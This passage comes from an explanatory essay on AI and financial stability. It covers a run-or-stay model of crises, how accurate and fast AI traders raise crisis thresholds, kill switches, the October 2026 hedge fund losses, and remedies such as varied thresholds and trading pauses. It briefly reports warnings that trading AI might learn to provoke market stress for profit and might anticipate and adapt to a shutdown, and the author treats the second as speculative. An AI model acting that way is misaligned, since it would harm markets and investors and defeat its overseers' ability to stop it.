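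Investors have only noisy estimates of θ, and each runs if their estimate is below a certain level. For an investor whose estimate is exactly at that level, any share of runners between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying pays bθ − c on average. This equals the payoff from running when

θ = c / b

and a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below this threshold. If b is 5 and c is 2, the threshold is 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.35 could survive if a third of investors ran, and everyone would earn 3 if they all stayed. But it still collapses, because too many investors expect others to run.

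AI could affect this outcome in three ways. One is by making investors' estimates more accurate, which leaves the threshold where it is but makes their behaviour change more abruptly near it. The table shows how the share of investors who run in the example depends on how far their estimates can be from the truth.

| Resilience | Estimates within 0.1 of the truth | Estimates within 0.01 of the truth |
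|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% |

With accurate estimates, nobody runs needlessly when the system is safe, but almost everyone runs once resilience is slightly too low.

If investors rely mostly on the same public signal, the model can have more than one equilibrium, so the same conditions can lead to either a widespread run or calm. A turbulence index computed from public prices could act as such a signal if many firms use the same threshold.

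Speed raises the threshold itself. Suppose a share μ of investors are AI systems that can always get out in time, while a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p. The threshold becomes

θ = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c / b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI systems, 0.3 when half of investors are AI systems and 0.4 when all are. The system must be stronger to survive when investors can leave faster.

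These results depend on simple assumptions. In the model, running is free and investors can't sell part of a position. A real firm pays to sell and to buy back. If running cost 0.5 in the example, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

The AI in the model is accurate, which is in some tension with the paper's own argument that AI is least reliable in crises, because each crisis has unique features that past data don't contain. An OOD alarm is meant to detect this weakness. But if every firm responds to the alarm by selling, the effect on prices is the same as if they had all received bad news.

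### Kill switches and central banks

EU and UK rules require each firm to be able to cancel its own orders, but they don't coordinate those cancellations. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a December 2025 conference, that authorities can't simply turn AI off in a crisis. Financial firms may depend on it to function, and shutting it down could cause more disruption than leaving it on. Many AI systems interact across institutions, and some might anticipate a shutdown and adapt.

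The point about dependence is convincing for trading, since a market maker may run its hedging and quotes on the same system. The idea that AI would adapt to a shutdown is more speculative, and a model that only forecasts returns couldn't adapt in this way.

Danielsson suggests that central banks commit in advance to lending or buying when prices fall by a set amount. In the run-or-stay model, a promise that raises resilience from 0.35 to 0.45 would prevent the crisis, and the central bank might never have to act on it. But firms might take larger positions because they expect a rescue, or might trade to trigger one.

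The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. This could happen if many firms use the same few models or datasets, or independently arrive at similar designs. Firms that trade with borrowed money might then have to sell at the same time, partly because each ignores its own effect on the market. AI systems might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The bank found that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread.

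### How alarms could calm a market

The same technology could make crises milder. A system that stays in the market during a moderate shock may buy what others are selling, which Danielsson calls a stabilising force. The Bank of England adds that better risk management could make forced sales less likely, and that more customised investments could make portfolios less similar.

Firms are much less likely to sell all at once if they use different models. Suppose 100 firms of equal size each have a 30% chance of an alarm on a bad day, each sells if its alarm goes off, and a crisis occurs if more than 40 sell. The chance of a crisis that day is 30% if they all use the same model, and about 1% if their alarms are independent. Real firms fall somewhere in between, because even different models receive the same prices.

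Selling some shares early can also reduce later selling. Suppose a fund has $20 million of capital, holds $100 million of shares and can hold shares worth at most five times its capital. After a 10% fall, it has $90 million of shares and $10 million of capital, so it has to sell $40 million in a falling market. If an alarm had led it to sell $40 million before the fall, it would have $54 million of shares and $14 million of capital, and wouldn't need to sell any more.

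This works only if the alarm comes before the crash. In Sanderink's live test on AI stocks, the alarm came early, but the large cut came after the worst week.

### The losses of October 2026

Many hedge funds lost money at the same time in October 2026, as investors questioned AI spending and inflation data raised expectations of higher US interest rates. The table uses figures from Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* and Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) and *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026).

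| Fund or index | Return in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.87% |
| PivotalPath's index of market-neutral share funds | −2.48% |
| Chinese market-neutral quantitative strategies | −3% to −5% |
| Chinese quantitative strategies linked to the CSI 300 | −11% |
| Chinese quantitative funds tracking the CSI 1000 | −16.7% |
| D.E. Shaw's Composite fund | +0.7% |
| Quantedge | +7.2% |

The market-neutral index had its worst October on record, based on preliminary data. The Chinese funds that only buy shares lost money mostly because the market fell, but all six strategies also trailed their benchmarks, by up to 4.4 percentage points.

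The worst day for many funds was 15 October. Systematic funds that buy and short shares lost about 1%, according to Goldman Sachs data in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日* (许, 2026) puts the loss at 3.7 standard deviations. By mid-morning, the shares that funds most commonly held had fallen and those they most commonly shorted had risen. This matches the two-fund example for August 2007 and suggests that managers were closing both long and short positions.

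Goldman described this as the third "once in five years" event in ten months. If such events occurred independently once every five years, the chance of at least three in ten months would be about one in 1,500. Risk models fitted on earlier years were therefore probably out of date.

Hedge funds cut their borrowing at the fastest pace since March (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*, 2026). Trend-following funds also had their worst week in two years (Hedgeweek, *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off*, 2026). The gains at D.E. Shaw and Quantedge show that not every quantitative firm held the losing positions.

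Public reports show crowded positions and joint selling, but not whether OOD alarms contributed. Loss limits, volatility rules, margin calls and managers' own decisions could all have produced the same sales. To find out, regulators would need records from many firms of when each alarm went off and what the firm did next. Danielsson proposes that authorities track which AI models firms use and whether their risk moves together. Authorities could add alarm times to that data.

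### Varied thresholds, slower selling and pauses

If firms use different thresholds, they are less likely to sell at the same time. Suppose ten firms would each push the market down another 0.4 percentage points by selling. If they all sell after a 5% fall, the total fall reaches 9%. If their thresholds are 5%, 5.5%, 6% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 5.4% and the selling stops. But if each sale pushes the market down 0.6 points, every sale triggers the next and the fall reaches 11%, as it would with a single threshold.

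Firms also have little reason to choose a high threshold, because those that sell last get the worst prices. Berman describes another problem with varied rules from May 2010, when firms' pauses began at different times and worked in different ways. He compares the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. Varied thresholds are therefore more useful for spreading out sales than for deciding when market makers stop quoting.

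Slower selling gives buyers time to arrive. Within the year before the flash crash, the manager of the mutual fund involved had taken five hours over a trade of similar size or larger. This time, the algorithm finished in about 20 minutes because it based its speed on trading volume, which was high even though there were few real buyers. A rule for gradual selling should therefore limit the sale's price impact and speed as well as its share of volume. In the simulation with language-model agents, splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes entirely. However, selling gradually means that each firm keeps its risk for longer, while much of the benefit goes to others.

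When an exchange pauses trading, everyone in that market stops at once, so no firm loses its place by waiting. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced five-minute halts for individual shares that moved 10% within five minutes. About a dozen shares triggered them in the first few months. Berman favoured price bands instead, which block trades outside set limits but let trading continue within them.

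Pauses can also cause problems. While a market is paused, nobody can sell or adjust a hedge there, and traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts. Prices can also keep falling in related markets that stay open, as they did for individual shares in 2010. A pause works best when potential buyers need time to check their data. It helps much less when funds have to sell to repay lenders, because they still have to sell when trading resumes.
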